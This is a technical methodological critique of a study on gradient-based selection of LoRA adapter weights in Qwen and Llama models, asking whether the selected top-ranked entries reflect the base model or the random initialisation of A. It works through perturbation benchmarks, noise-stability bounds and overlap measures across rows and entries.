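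Sehanobish and Lovering describe the gradient in supervised fine-tuning as "nearly rank-1". They report effective ranks of 1.5 to 4.0 for the three Qwen2.5 base models on GSM8K, but they don't define effective rank. The other two metrics in the same comparison measure how well gradients from successive training steps agree. Effective rank may also measure similarity between steps, in which case it would be weak evidence of how close one layer's G is to rank-1.

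When G has several important directions, the gradient of an entry is a sum of row-times-column products, one for each direction. Rows that depend on different directions will then score highest in different columns. In the invented example, row 1 might score highest in column 2 and row 2 in column 1.

### The effect of A when G has any rank

A simple result holds whatever the rank of G. The entries of A are normally distributed with variance 2/d, and G doesn't depend on A while B is zero. The inner product of a row of G with a random row of A is then also normally distributed, with a spread proportional to the length of the row of G:

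Ŝᵢⱼ = √(2/d) × ‖Gᵢ‖ × |zᵢⱼ|

Here ‖Gᵢ‖ is the length of row i of G, and zᵢⱼ is a standard normal variable that depends on the draw of A. The length ‖Gᵢ‖ acts as the row factor and sets the typical score in row i of B. Within a row, the values of z are independent, so the ranking of the entries depends only on the draw of A.

The rank of G affects only how the values of z in different rows are related. If G has rank one, the values of z are the same in every row, apart from their signs, and all rows favour the same columns. If two rows of G are perpendicular, the values of z in those rows are unrelated.

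How much the random draw affects whether an entry makes the top k depends on how far its row's typical score is from the cut-off. If the typical score is ten times the cut-off, an entry in that row has a 92 per cent chance of being in the set, so nearly the whole row is included under any draw. The chance falls to 32 per cent if the typical score equals the cut-off, and to 0.3 per cent if it is a third of the cut-off. The set would therefore change little between draws if most of its entries came from rows with very high typical scores, but a great deal if many came from rows near or below the cut-off.

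The distribution of scores shows that rows differ widely. If every row in the network had the same typical score, so that entries differed only because of the random draw, the highest of the 20.6 million scores would be only about eight times the median. The actual top scores are 100 to 1,000 times the median. Differences between rows, including rows in separate modules and layers, must account for most of that gap, and they come mainly from the base model and the data. The base model therefore has a large influence on the ranking, although it does not affect the order within a row.

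F̂ could depend less on the random draw of A than Ŝ does, because it averages squared gradients over the examples, and each example has its own G. If the rows of G pointed in unrelated directions on different examples, each example would give an entry a separate random value of z, and averaging 50 squares would remove most of the randomness. If they all pointed the same way, F̂ would depend on A as much as Ŝ does. Sehanobish and Lovering found that gradients from successive supervised training steps on GSM8K were closely aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.78 to 0.96. This suggests that averaging does little to reduce F̂'s dependence on A, but they report the perturbation test only for Ŝ.

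Adding up the scores in each row removes much of the randomness. Hao and colleagues use the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result on random projections, to show that multiplying by a random A roughly preserves the relative lengths of the rows of G. The length of a row of B's gradient typically varies by about 12 per cent between draws of A at rank 32, and by about 25 per cent at rank 8. Sehanobish and Lovering also tried selecting whole rows of B, which they describe as independent of A. This is nearly true when r is large. Within a single matrix, it is exactly true when G has rank one, because every row is then multiplied by the same column factors.

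### Why column numbers have no fixed meaning

A column of B affects the network only through the row of A it is paired with. Swapping rows 3 and 7 of A along with columns 3 and 7 of B would leave the product BA unchanged, and so the network's output too. The scores would move with the columns. Since the rows of A are independent draws from the same distribution, the swapped A is as likely as the original. Averaged over draws, entries in columns 3 and 7 of the same row of B must therefore have the same chance of selection, whatever the base model.

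Methods that use more than one A have to account for this pairing. Hao and colleagues point out that one can't replace A partway through ordinary LoRA training, because the B trained so far would no longer fit. They instead update W directly, which lets them change the random matrix at intervals, such as after accumulating gradients over several batches. Malekmohammadi and colleagues use separate machines that each draw their own A, and they combine the products BA rather than the B matrices. Averaging the B matrices entry by entry would mix columns that correspond to unrelated directions.

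Any one draw also passes on only a small part of G. As a result, when Hao and colleagues trained a small image classifier with a rank of 8, it did worse with one fixed random matrix than with full training. Drawing a new matrix at every step largely closed the gap.

In the perturbation test, the column numbers of B keep some of their meaning because row 3 of A′ partly resembles row 3 of A. The resemblance is close at ε = 0.1 and much weaker at ε = 2. It disappears with a fresh draw of A, so row 5, column 3 of B then refers to a different direction of change in the network.

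The main text's description fits this analysis better than the appendix's does. The base model can influence which rows of B the selected entries come from, and therefore which modules and layers, but any preference between entries in the same row must come from the random draw of A.

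## What survival of a small perturbation shows

Sehanobish and Lovering infer from the high overlap at ε ≤ 0.1 that the selected set reflects the base model and not the random draw of A. They don't spell out how the conclusion follows, but the argument seems to need three steps:

1. The selected set keeps more than 92 per cent of its entries when A changes by up to a tenth of its size.
2. A set that came from the draw of A would not survive such a change.
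3. The selected set therefore reflects the base model.

The paper's measurements support the first step. The paper doesn't argue for the second step or test it, since it never calculates how many entries a set determined entirely by A would lose. The only comparison is with a pair of random sets, which would share less than 0.1 per cent of their entries.

That comparison is wrong here because the two scorings used almost identical matrices, A and A′, rather than unrelated ones. At ε = 0.1, the correlation between their entries is 0.995, so nearly any set derived from A will resemble the one derived from A′, whatever the base model contributes.

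### A ranking that depends only on A

A simple counterexample is the set of 10,000 entries of A with the largest absolute values. A random number generator alone determines this set, so replacing the base model with any other network of the same layer sizes would not change it.

In the adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest 10,000 entries of A all exceed about 0.117 in absolute value, while noise at ε = 0.1 moves a typical entry by only 0.0036. By the same calculation as the benchmark below, about 86 per cent of these entries would remain among the largest 10,000 after the noise is added. A set that does not depend on the base model would therefore comfortably pass a test of this kind.

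The ranking survives a small perturbation because the size of each entry changes continuously with A, so a little noise changes it only slightly. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025), which studies rankings of training examples, points out that membership of a top-k set changes only when an item moves past the cut-off. Small noise can move an item past the cut-off only if the item was already close to it.

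The scores of B are also continuous. While B is zero, its gradient is GAᵀ and G does not depend on A, so adding noise to A changes the gradient only in proportion to the noise. A slight change in A therefore cannot have a large effect on a score. The top entries of B would survive a small perturbation even if G consisted of random numbers.

Malekmohammadi and colleagues describe A as a random perturbation of the gradients rather than a store of knowledge. A could still have a large influence on the ranking, because a matrix can reorder scores without storing any knowledge.

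### The equal-rows benchmark

The observed overlap is better compared with the overlap that would occur if the base model favoured no row of B. If every row in the network had gradients of the same typical size, an entry's score would be a constant times |z|, where z is a standard normal variable that depends on the draw of A. Ranking the entries by score would then mean ranking them by |z|.

Adding noise to A adds an independent normal variable w to each z. After rescaling, which affects all entries equally and leaves the ranking alone, the new value is

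z′ = (z + εw) / √(1 + ε²)

The old and new values are both standard normal, and their correlation is 1/√(1 + ε²).

The next step is to find the cut-off. The adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B has 20.6 million entries in B, so the top 10,000 are 0.0485 per cent of the total. A standard normal variable exceeds 3.49 in absolute value with that probability, which puts the cut-off t at 3.49. The expected overlap is the probability that an entry is beyond the cut-off after the perturbation, given that it was beyond it before:

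expected overlap = P(|z′| > t, given |z| > t)

For small ε, the expected loss is close to 1.5ε. It exceeds ε because the normal density falls so quickly this far from zero that most selected entries are only just above the cut-off. Half of them have |z| between 3.49 and 3.67. At ε = 0.1, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, which is enough to push many of these below the cut-off.

The benchmark values in the next table are this probability, calculated for the adapter sizes that Sehanobish and Lovering list. Their paper doesn't include such a benchmark. The observed values are the overlaps from their perturbation test.

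| ε | 1.5B, benchmark | 1.5B, observed | 3B, benchmark | 3B, observed | 7B, benchmark | 7B, observed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 92.6% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 96.7% | 92.2% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 85.2% | 92.4% | 84.7% | 93.5% | 84.5% | 93.7% |

Besides equal rows, the calculation assumes that the entries of A are normally distributed, as they are in Sehanobish and Lovering, and that both scorings use the same examples. It also assumes that B contains enough unrelated values of z for the cut-off to stay nearly the same. If each layer's G were close to rank one, thousands of entries in a column would rise and fall together, and the overlap in a single test could be well above or below the benchmark.

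### How much of the overlap needs explaining

At ε = 0.1, the set would keep about 85 per cent of its members even if the ranking depended only on the draw of A, and 100 per cent if it did not depend on A at all. The observed 92 to 94 per cent is roughly halfway between these values for the smallest model and slightly more than halfway for the others. These figures are less close to perfect than they sound, because the baseline is about 85 per cent rather than zero.

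Survival exceeds the benchmark by a modest 7 to 9 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 3.5 to 4.6 at ε = 0.05 and at most 1 at ε = 0.01. The difference looks larger when expressed as losses. At ε = 0.1, the smallest model lost 7.6 per cent of its set, against the benchmark's 14.8 per cent, and the other two each lost a little over 40 per cent of the predicted amount.

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If the entries moved independently, the overlap would vary by only about 0.4 points between perturbations. Entries that share a column may move together, which would increase the variation, but the gap has the same sign for all three models at all three levels.

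The most likely cause of the excess overlap is that rows of B differ in their typical scores, which the wide spread of scores also suggests. When rows differ, most of the selected entries come from rows with high typical scores, and these entries can be further above the selection cutoff relative to the noise they receive. At small ε, differences between rows can only raise the expected overlap above the benchmark, so some excess is expected in any real network.

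The large gap between the top scores and the median protects the set less against noise in A than against a small data sample. Noise in A changes an entry's score in proportion to the typical score of its row, so an entry in a row with a typical score 100 times the median receives 100 times as much noise. Whether the entry stays in the set depends on how far its score is above the cut-off, relative to its row's typical score.

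### Different sets with the same overlap

We can't use the overlaps up to ε = 0.1 to work backwards from the excess to the share of the set that the base model determines. Two invented versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter adapter show this.

In the first, the whole set comes from a small group of rows whose typical score is two thirds of the cut-off. About 13 per cent of the entries in those rows are in the set. At rank 32, the group would contain about 2,300 of the roughly 645,000 rows. The base model determines which rows are in the group, and the draw of A determines which of their entries are selected.

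In the second version, 62 per cent of the set comes from rows whose typical score is ten times the cut-off, where 92 per cent of entries make the set in any given draw. The other 38 per cent comes from ordinary rows, where the cut-off is 3.49 times the typical score and an entry needs an exceptionally lucky draw to make the set. The last column of the table gives the expected share of the set that a fresh draw of A would select again.

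| Adapter | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | Fresh draw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal rows | 98.5% | 92.6% | 85.2% | 0.05% |
| Small group of moderately favoured rows | 99.2% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 13% |
| Strongly favoured rows and ordinary rows | 99.2% | 96.1% | 92.3% | 57% |
| Observed, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 92.4% | not reported |

Both invented adapters match the observed overlaps to within 0.3 points at all three noise levels, but a fresh draw of the random initialisation would replace 87 per cent of the top-ranked set in one and 43 per cent in the other. Neither percentage is an estimate for the real model, and many other mixtures of rows would fit the overlaps as well.

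A set is locally stable if it changes little when A changes little, and independent of the initialisation if it would be the same for an unrelated A. Independence implies local stability, but not the reverse. In the first row of the table, which is the clearest example, 85 per cent of the set survives at ε = 0.1 but almost none of it survives a fresh draw of A. Sehanobish and Lovering draw a conclusion about independence, but their perturbations up to ε = 0.1 measure local stability.

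### The best reply

Sehanobish and Lovering could answer that the overlap is above the benchmark in every case. If only the draw of A mattered, the smallest model should have lost about 1,480 of its 10,000 entries at ε = 0.1, but it lost only 760. They could add that they also scored their models with fresh random matrices and found the same modules and layers each time.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that the ranking is only noise from A. The excess and the fresh draws are two different kinds of evidence that rows differ in their typical scores. Together they make a reasonable case that the base model, the data and the loss influence where the selected entries are.

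Survival of a small perturbation doesn't support the claim about individual entries. Differences between rows are enough to produce the excess, and within a row the random draw of A still determines the order. The comparison across fresh draws counts entries only by module and layer, so it can't show whether the same entries recur.

Some of the differences between rows could come from the network's architecture rather than from pretraining. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 24 query heads share eight key-value heads, so each output of the V module feeds three query heads and receives gradients through all of them. This would also be true of an untrained network with the same architecture. The perturbation test changes only A, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of architecture.

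### The same question about feature attributions

Researchers have argued over a similar inference about feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by its effect on a network's output. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how well these scores survive small changes to the image. They took 512 images that a network had classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8. The network's predictions stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000 under each of the three attribution methods they compared.

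Ghorbani and colleagues warn that unstable scores may reflect the network rather than a fault in the methods. A gradient-based score measures the network's sensitivity at one particular input. The network's gradients can change direction sharply between two nearly identical images, so the score may be correct for both images and still differ between them. They also note that in a purely linear model the scores would not depend on the input, and so would be perfectly stable.

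The scores of B resemble the linear case more than the image case, because B's gradients are exactly linear in A while B is zero. The instability that Ghorbani and colleagues found comes from curvature, and there is no curvature when A is perturbed at this point. A high overlap at small ε was therefore predictable before the test.

A stable attribution method can still explain nothing. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) describes how researchers came to judge attribution methods by their sensitivity. But Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that the least sensitive explanation is a constant one, which gives the same scores whatever the input. They therefore pair sensitivity with infidelity, a measure of how poorly the scores predict changes in the network's output when the input changes substantially. They found that moderate smoothing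 could improve both, so stability is still worth having, but it can't replace a check against the network.

### Reusing a set when A changes slightly

The perturbation test shows that few selected entries are so close to the cut-off that a tiny change in A removes them. At ε = 0.01, the set lost about 1 per cent of its entries. It would have lost far more if numerical error or near-ties had decided much of the ranking.

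Someone who stores or converts an adapter may round A to bfloat16, the 16-bit number format that Sehanobish and Lovering use for scoring. Rounding changes each entry by at most 0.4 per cent, which is less than the smallest change they tested, so a set selected with the rounded matrix should be almost the same as one selected with the original.

They also recommend computing the set once and reusing it in training runs with different learning rates or lengths. A set of 10,000 entries takes less than 40 kilobytes. The results support reusing the set as long as every run uses the same A, or one within a few per cent of it. But a list of positions in B doesn't show which A produced it, and a training script with a new random seed will usually generate a different A. Anyone who reuses the set should save A with it, or the seed and settings needed to regenerate A.

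## How to read falling overlap at larger perturbations

The overlap between the two selected sets falls steeply once ε exceeds 0.1. Sehanobish and Lovering call this "expected", because A scales the gradient signal reaching B.

Overlap should be expected to fall as the perturbations to A grow, but this means that the set of weights ranked most important depends on the random initialisation of A. A set that depended only on the base model would stay the same however A changed. Scaling also accounts for almost none of the lost overlap.

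### Length and direction

Adding noise to A changes its length and direction. Two random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly always close to perpendicular, so by Pythagoras' theorem A′ is about √(1 + ε²) times as long as A. This factor is 1.005 at ε = 0.1, 1.41 at ε = 1 and 2.24 at ε = 2. The noise has the same relative size in every layer, so the extra length raises every score in the network by nearly the same factor and does not change the ranking.

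Only the change in direction reorders the entries. The angle θ between A and A′ measures it and follows from the same right-angled triangle:

tan θ = ε

An ε of 0.1 turns A by about 6 degrees, an ε of 1 by 45 degrees and an ε of 2 by 63 degrees. A fresh random draw of A is at about 90 degrees to the original. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) also found a cosine similarity of 0.026, or 88.5 degrees, between LoRA updates trained from different random seeds, and attributed this to A being drawn at random and changing little during training.

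Even the largest perturbation, ε = 2, changes the direction of A less than a fresh draw would, because A′ still contains the whole of A. The size of the change can suggest the opposite, since the noise at ε = 2 is twice as long as A, while the difference between two independent draws is only √2, or about 1.41, times as long. Even ε = 10 gives an angle of only 84 degrees between A and A′. Testing what happens at 90 degrees requires replacing A instead of adding more noise to it.

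### The benchmark at larger angles

The equal-rows benchmark is the overlap to expect if the base model favoured no row of B. Its formula is the same at these angles. The next table compares the benchmark with the overlaps that Sehanobish and Lovering observed.

| ε | Angle | 1.5B, benchmark | 1.5B, observed | 3B, benchmark | 3B, observed | 7B, benchmark | 7B, observed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
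| 0.25 | 14° | 64.5% | 82.3% | 63.5% | 84.0% | 62.9% | 84.0% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 37.8% | 63.3% | 36.3% | 70.4% | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| 1 | 45° | 12.3% | 42.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 10.5% | 49.0% |
| 2 | 63° | 2.2% | 27.3% | 1.8% | 42.0% | 1.6% | 42.3% |

The results at large perturbations are better evidence for Sehanobish and Lovering's claim about the base model than the results at small ones, though they base the claim on the small ones and explain away the large ones. The observed overlap is only 7 to 9 points above the benchmark at ε = 0.1, but it is 30 to 43 points above at ε = 1 and at least 12 times the benchmark at ε = 2.

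Larger perturbations also distinguish cases that the small ones could not. The two invented adapters with favoured rows matched the smallest model's overlaps equally well up to ε = 0.1, but their curves differ greatly at larger ε.

| Adapter | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | Fresh draw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal rows | 64.5% | 37.8% | 12.3% | 2.2% | 0.05% |
| Small group of moderately favoured rows | 81.2% | 64.9% | 42.8% | 24.8% | 13% |
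| Strongly favoured rows and ordinary rows | 82.8% | 71.9% | 61.9% | 58.0% | 57% |
| Observed, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 82.3% | 63.3% | 42.3% | 27.3% | not reported |

The moderately favoured group's overlap stays within three points of the real model's throughout. For the adapter with strongly favoured rows, overlap is 31 points too high at ε = 2 (63 degrees), so that adapter no longer fits. Other mixtures of rows could still fit, but they would all have to lose most of the top-ranked set by that point.

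### The slope at the origin

At small ε, overlap falls roughly in proportion to ε. The slope depends on how many selected entries are just above the cut-off, with the gap measured relative to the typical score in each entry's row. The slope is a poor guide to the effect of a fresh draw, since the two invented adapters have nearly identical slopes.

### The floor

The floor is the overlap that remains at 90 degrees, when the two matrices have nothing in common. It equals the average chance that a selected entry would be selected again under an independent draw. Because the columns are numbered arbitrarily, a high floor means that much of the set comes from the same rows of B each time, not that the base model determines which entries within those rows are selected.

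Trained adapters show a similar split between rows and columns. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) trained LoRA adapters with the same loss from two random seeds and compared the main direction of each update. The directions agreed at 0.99 on the output side, which corresponds to the rows of B, but at only 0.07 on the input side, where the update has to use directions that A supplies. The comparison covers only two seeds and looks at whole updates after training, but it makes a floor in the ranking of rows plausible.

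Sehanobish and Lovering stop at ε = 2, and none of their appendices reports the overlap at 90 degrees. Their last two points nevertheless put limits on it. When A is normally distributed, the expected overlap has the form

overlap = F + c₁ cos²θ + c₂ cos⁴θ + …

where F is the floor and none of the coefficients is negative. This is a standard result about sets under Gaussian noise. Odd powers of the cosine drop out because reversing the sign of A leaves every score unchanged. It follows that the overlap can't rise between 63 and 90 degrees, so the value at ε = 2 is an upper limit on the floor. It also follows that, plotted against cos²θ, the curve gets flatter towards 90 degrees.

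For the smallest model, the overlap falls by 15.0 points between ε = 1 and ε = 2, while cos²θ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The overlap can fall no faster as cos²θ drops the remaining 0.2 to zero, so it can lose at most another 10.0 points, which puts the floor between 17 and 27 per cent. The same calculation gives a floor of 34 to 42 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter model and 38 to 42 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

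These limits apply to averages over many draws, and the published figures include no measure of spread. An error of one point in the overlap at ε = 2 would move the lower limit by 1.7 points, so the limits are a guide to what a fresh draw should show but can't replace one. Still, they are far above the overlap that agreement on modules and layers alone would produce, which for the largest model was roughly 4 per cent, or 9 per cent if the selected entries were concentrated in two layers. The rest of the overlap must come from a preference for particular rows within those modules and layers.

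Another measurement by Sehanobish and Lovering suggests that typical scores differ between rows. In the early layers of the two larger models, the top 0.1 per cent of a layer's entries captured 40 to 80 times as much of the squared gradient as a random set of that size. If all rows in a layer had equal typical scores, the factor would be about 13. Differences between a layer's modules could explain part of this gap, so the measurement is weaker evidence about rows than the floor is.

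### The half-way point

The half-way point is the angle at which the overlap is midway between 100 per cent and the floor. It measures how far A can turn before most of the part of the set that depends on the random initialisation has changed.

The angle at which overlap falls to 50 per cent depends on the floor as well as on how quickly the ranking changes. The smallest model reaches 50 per cent at just under 40 degrees and the 3-billion-parameter model at a little over 50, which makes the smaller model's ranking look much more fragile. Allowing for the limits on the floor, all three models are half-way down to their floors at between about 25 and 31 degrees. The benchmark, whose floor is almost zero, is half-way down at about 20. The models differ mainly in how much of the set stays the same whatever the draw, and much less in how quickly the rest changes.

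### Near-ties and noisy scores

Many of the lost entries may have fallen just below the cutoff and still be in the new top 20,000, so a falling curve need not mean that the draw of A has reordered the whole ranking.

With equal rows and ε = 0.1, about 15 per cent of the set leaves the top 10,000 but only 0.6 per cent leaves the top 20,000, so nearly all the losses are near misses. At ε = 1, 88 per cent leaves the top 10,000 and 82 per cent leaves the top 20,000. In the benchmark, near-ties can therefore account for most of the loss at 6 degrees but very little of it at 45 degrees. Sehanobish and Lovering don't report where the lost entries ended up, so the corresponding figures for the real models are unknown.

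Noise in the scores can also keep overlap low, even when both rankings estimate the same thing. For example, *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy of a prognostic gene signature* repeatedly drew random subsets from the same 1,372 samples and selected the 100 genes most strongly linked to survival in each subset. The selected sets shared an average of 1.33 per cent of their genes when each subset had 100 samples, and 16.56 per cent when each had 600.

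Noise is unlikely to explain the fall in overlap when A changes. Both scorings appear to use the same 50 examples, so the sampling error in the gradient G is the same in both and can only make the two rankings more alike. Rounding errors can differ between the scorings, but overlap falls very little at ε = 0.01, so they can have little effect. Repeating the test at ε = 1 with several hundred examples would settle the matter, because the overlap would rise if noise in G were the cause and hardly change if the draw of A were.

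### Whether the benchmark's assumptions create the excess

The benchmark assumes that the scores are normally distributed and that enough of them are unrelated to keep the cut-off steady. If either assumption were badly wrong, the gap between the benchmark and the observed overlap might provide no information about the base model.

Sehanobish and Lovering draw A from a normal distribution, so each entry's mean gradient is exactly normal no matter how irregular G is.

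Independence is more doubtful because the gradients have low rank. In the extreme case of rank one and equal rows, all the entries in a column of B would enter or leave the selected set together. The smallest model's adapter has 6,272 columns with about 3,300 entries each, so its selected set would be roughly three columns. The overlap in a single test would then be close to zero, one third, two thirds or 100 per cent, and a high value could occur by chance.

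A 1985 theorem by Christer Borell limits the overlap without assuming independence. For any one entry of B, the matrices A that would put it in the selected set form a region, and the overlap depends on how often noise carries A out of that region. Borell proved that, among regions of equal probability, noise carries A out of a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) least often. *Binary Mechanisms under Privacy-Preserving Noise* (2023) gives the inequality as a formula, and *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) proves that noise carries A out of any other shape more often.

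If every entry had the same chance of selection, Borell's theorem would therefore cap the expected overlap for any scoring rule and any pattern of dependence between entries. For the smallest model, the cap is 66 per cent at ε = 0.25, 40 per cent at 0.5, 14 per cent at 1 and 2.9 per cent at 2. These caps are only slightly above the benchmark, and the observed overlaps are far above both. The cap is lower for the two larger models.

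Dependence could still make a single test misleading, but a quantity that averages at most 2.9 per cent can't reach 27.3 per cent in more than 11 per cent of tests. For each of the larger models, with overlaps of about 42 per cent, the limit is 7 per cent of tests. If the three models had independent draws, the probability of all three results at ε = 2 would be at most about one in 2,000. The remaining explanation is that some entries are much more likely to be selected than others. Those differences come from the base model (including its architecture), the data and the loss.

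### A better benchmark

A more realistic benchmark would use the model's own gradients. An experimenter could compute G, rescale all its rows to the same length and then multiply it by many pairs of A and A′. This would remove any bias towards particular rows but keep the real dependence between rows. It would also show how much the overlap varies from one pair to the next, which the formula doesn't.

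Geneticists do something similar when they compare lists of top genes. *Increasing Consistency of Disease Biomarker Prediction Across Datasets* shuffled the disease labels in each dataset, ran the full analysis 20 times on the shuffled data and obtained 400 chance overlaps for every pair of datasets. For some pairs, the overlaps were close to what independent genes would produce, but for others, dependence between the genes made apparently significant overlaps common despite the random labels.

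The benchmark should also differ from the real ranking in only one respect. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) describes a comparison that fails this requirement. While B is zero, gradient scores can select only entries of B, but an unrestricted random mask also selects from A. Any difference in results could therefore come from the choice of matrix instead of the scores. The paper restricts the random mask to B and gives it the same density as the scored selection.

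The equal-rows benchmark has a related weakness, because it removes the preference for modules and layers as well as the preference for rows. Equalising the rows only within each module of each layer would keep the preference for modules and layers. Any overlap above that level would be evidence that the base model favours particular output neurons, not just V or the early layers.

Sehanobish and Lovering report that one scoring takes between 5.5 and 8.5 seconds on a single GPU for these three models, excluding model loading. Measuring the floor directly with a hundred scorings, each using a fresh draw of A, would therefore take less than 15 minutes.

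## Agreement across fresh initialisations and repeated runs

Sehanobish and Lovering scored several models with fresh draws of A, but they counted the selected entries only by layer and module. These counts show whether the top-ranked weights stay in the same layers and modules when A is completely redrawn.

### Layers and modules under fresh draws of A

For this test they used Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with example answers, and again selected 10,000 entries of B. The Up and Down modules in the table below are part of the feed-forward block, as is Gate. Down writes the block's result back to the rest of the network.

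| Model | Share in layers 0 to 4 | Standard deviation | Modules with the largest shares |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.7% | 3.3 points | V 35.3%, Gate 23.5%, Up 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.9% | 0.2 points | V 53.9%, O 29.5%, Gate 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.4% | 0.6 points | Down 91.5%, V 6.6%, Up 0.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.8% | 1.8 points | V 51.3%, Down 46.7%, Up 1.3% |

These results come from four seeds, each scored with both Ŝ and F̂, which Sehanobish and Lovering describe as eight initialisations. The two scores for a seed presumably use the same A, so there are only four independent draws. Pooling the scores shouldn't hide much variation between draws, because the standard deviation also includes any difference between Ŝ and F̂. But four draws give only a rough estimate of that variation.

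The shares vary more than they would if entries were selected independently. Independent selection would give a standard deviation of about 0.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and between 0.2 and 0.5 points for the other models, but the reported values are roughly two to ten times as large. Differences between the two scores could explain some of the extra variation. Shared column factors would also add to it, because they bring many entries of one column into the set together.

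There is less evidence on modules than on layers. For Qwen2.5-7B, Sehanobish and Lovering give a spread only for V and O combined, which hold 83 per cent of the set with a standard deviation of 2 points. The split between V and O could vary even if that total stayed the same, and it does vary with the score used. On GSM8K, switching from Ŝ to F̂ raised O's share for this model from 38.2 to 54.0 per cent and lowered V's from 39.2 to 30.6 per cent.

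The data also affect the split. By Ŝ, V held 21.3 per cent of the 7-billion-parameter model's set on MATH and 39.2 per cent on GSM8K, compared with the 53.9 per cent in the table. O's share fell in the same order, from 59.9 to 38.2 to 29.5 per cent. V and O together held between 77 and 83 per cent in all three cases.

Stable layer shares were predictable, because A doesn't affect the typical score of a row and random variation largely averages out over so many entries. The result rules out A as the cause of the preference for early layers, but the model's weights, its architecture, the data and the loss remain possible causes.

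Another comparison in the same paper is between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has the same architecture but was trained further to follow instructions. The early layers held only 18 per cent of the instruct model's set by Ŝ and 15 per cent by F̂. Unless the scoring data also changed, the difference between the models must come from their weights. It is far larger than the 0.2-point variation between draws of A, and it is the best evidence in the paper that the set's location reflects the particular network being fine-tuned.

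### Comparing entries, columns and rows

Sehanobish and Lovering don't report how many entries two fresh draws have in common, and the number would be hard to interpret because the numbering of B's columns is arbitrary. The problem goes beyond the order of the columns. Let Q be any rotation of r-dimensional space, where r is the rank of the adapter. Then

(BQᵀ)(QA) = BA

because QᵀQ is the identity matrix. Relabelling the columns is a special case, in which Q only changes the order of the rows of A. Since the entries of A are independent normal numbers with equal variance, QA is exactly as likely a draw as A. An adapter that starts from QA can make the same changes to the network as one that starts from A, but its individual entries have different gradients.

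Suppose a row of B has two entries, with gradients of 3 and 4. A rotation can turn these into 5 and 0. If the cut-off for selection is 4.5, the row has no selected entries before the rotation and one after. Only the length of the gradient, √(3² + 4²) = 5, stays the same.

When the two draws are independent, the columns under one have no counterparts under the other. At rank 32 in a layer with 1,536 inputs, even the closest of the 1,024 possible pairs of rows, one from each A, would typically have a cosine similarity below 0.1. An experimenter could reorder the columns to maximise the overlap between the two selected sets, but this would also raise the overlap between unrelated sets. The chance level would therefore have to include the same reordering step.

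Rows of B are easier to compare. Row 5 feeds the same output neuron under every draw, so two sets can agree on that row even if they select different columns within it. One way to measure this agreement is to count each set's entries in every row, take the smaller count for each row, sum these over all rows and divide by k. If one set has five entries in a given row and the other has three, that row adds three to the sum.

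Entry overlap and row overlap can give opposite impressions. The table shows both for the three invented adapters from the analysis of small perturbations, at rank 32 with 10,000 selected entries. The values are expected overlaps between two fresh draws, calculated with a fixed cut-off.

| Adapter | Same entries | Same rows |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal rows | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| Small group of moderately favoured rows | 13% | 75% |
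| Strongly favoured rows and ordinary rows | 57% | 60% |

In the second adapter, the base model almost entirely determines where the set lies, because all the selected entries come from the same 2,300 rows. Its entry overlap is only 13 per cent because each draw picks about four of the 32 entries in each row. The third adapter has a much higher entry overlap, but over a third of its set comes from ordinary rows that a fresh draw replaces almost completely. A researcher who compared only entries would conclude that the third adapter depends less on A than the second does, but comparing rows leads to the opposite conclusion.

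Sehanobish and Lovering's row-level method already produces the scores needed to compare selected rows across random draws of the initialisation. The sum of F̂ over a row is the average squared length of that row's gradient, so rotation does not change it. Row scores still vary somewhat because a fresh draw also selects different input directions. They report how well models perform after training on the selected rows, but not how far the rows agree between draws. Measuring that agreement would test their claim about the base model more directly than counts by layer.

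### Attention heads in BERT

Attention heads can be compared across seeds because a given head, such as head 3 of layer 5, starts every run with the same pretrained weights. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* made this comparison in 2020 with BERT-base, which has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. The randomly initialised part was the new output layer for each task.

For each of nine language tasks, the researchers fine-tuned the model from five random initialisations of the output layer. They scored each head by the average absolute change in the loss for a small change in that head's output. They then removed the lowest-scoring tenth of the heads and one feed-forward block, scored the rest again, and repeated this as long as the model kept at least 90 per cent of its original performance. The kappas of 0.15 to 0.32 measure how well the runs agreed on which heads remained.

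The study concludes from these values that the surviving set depends more on the random initialisation than on how useful particular pretrained weights are. The agreement is low, but even a kappa of 0.15 is well above chance, because random survival with 144 heads and five seeds would give a kappa of zero with a standard error of about 0.03. If half of the heads survived, two seeds would share about 58 to 66 per cent of their survivors, against 50 per cent by chance. Part of this excess may be agreement on layers, since heads in the early and middle layers survived most often on the task the study shows in detail.

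The five seeds also can't show that the output layer caused the disagreement, because the study scored the heads after fine-tuning, when differences in data order could already have affected the weights. Repeating the experiment with one output layer and five data orders would show how much of the disagreement comes from data order.

Agreement was low because most heads had similarly low scores. The researchers could therefore have removed any of these heads with about equal success.

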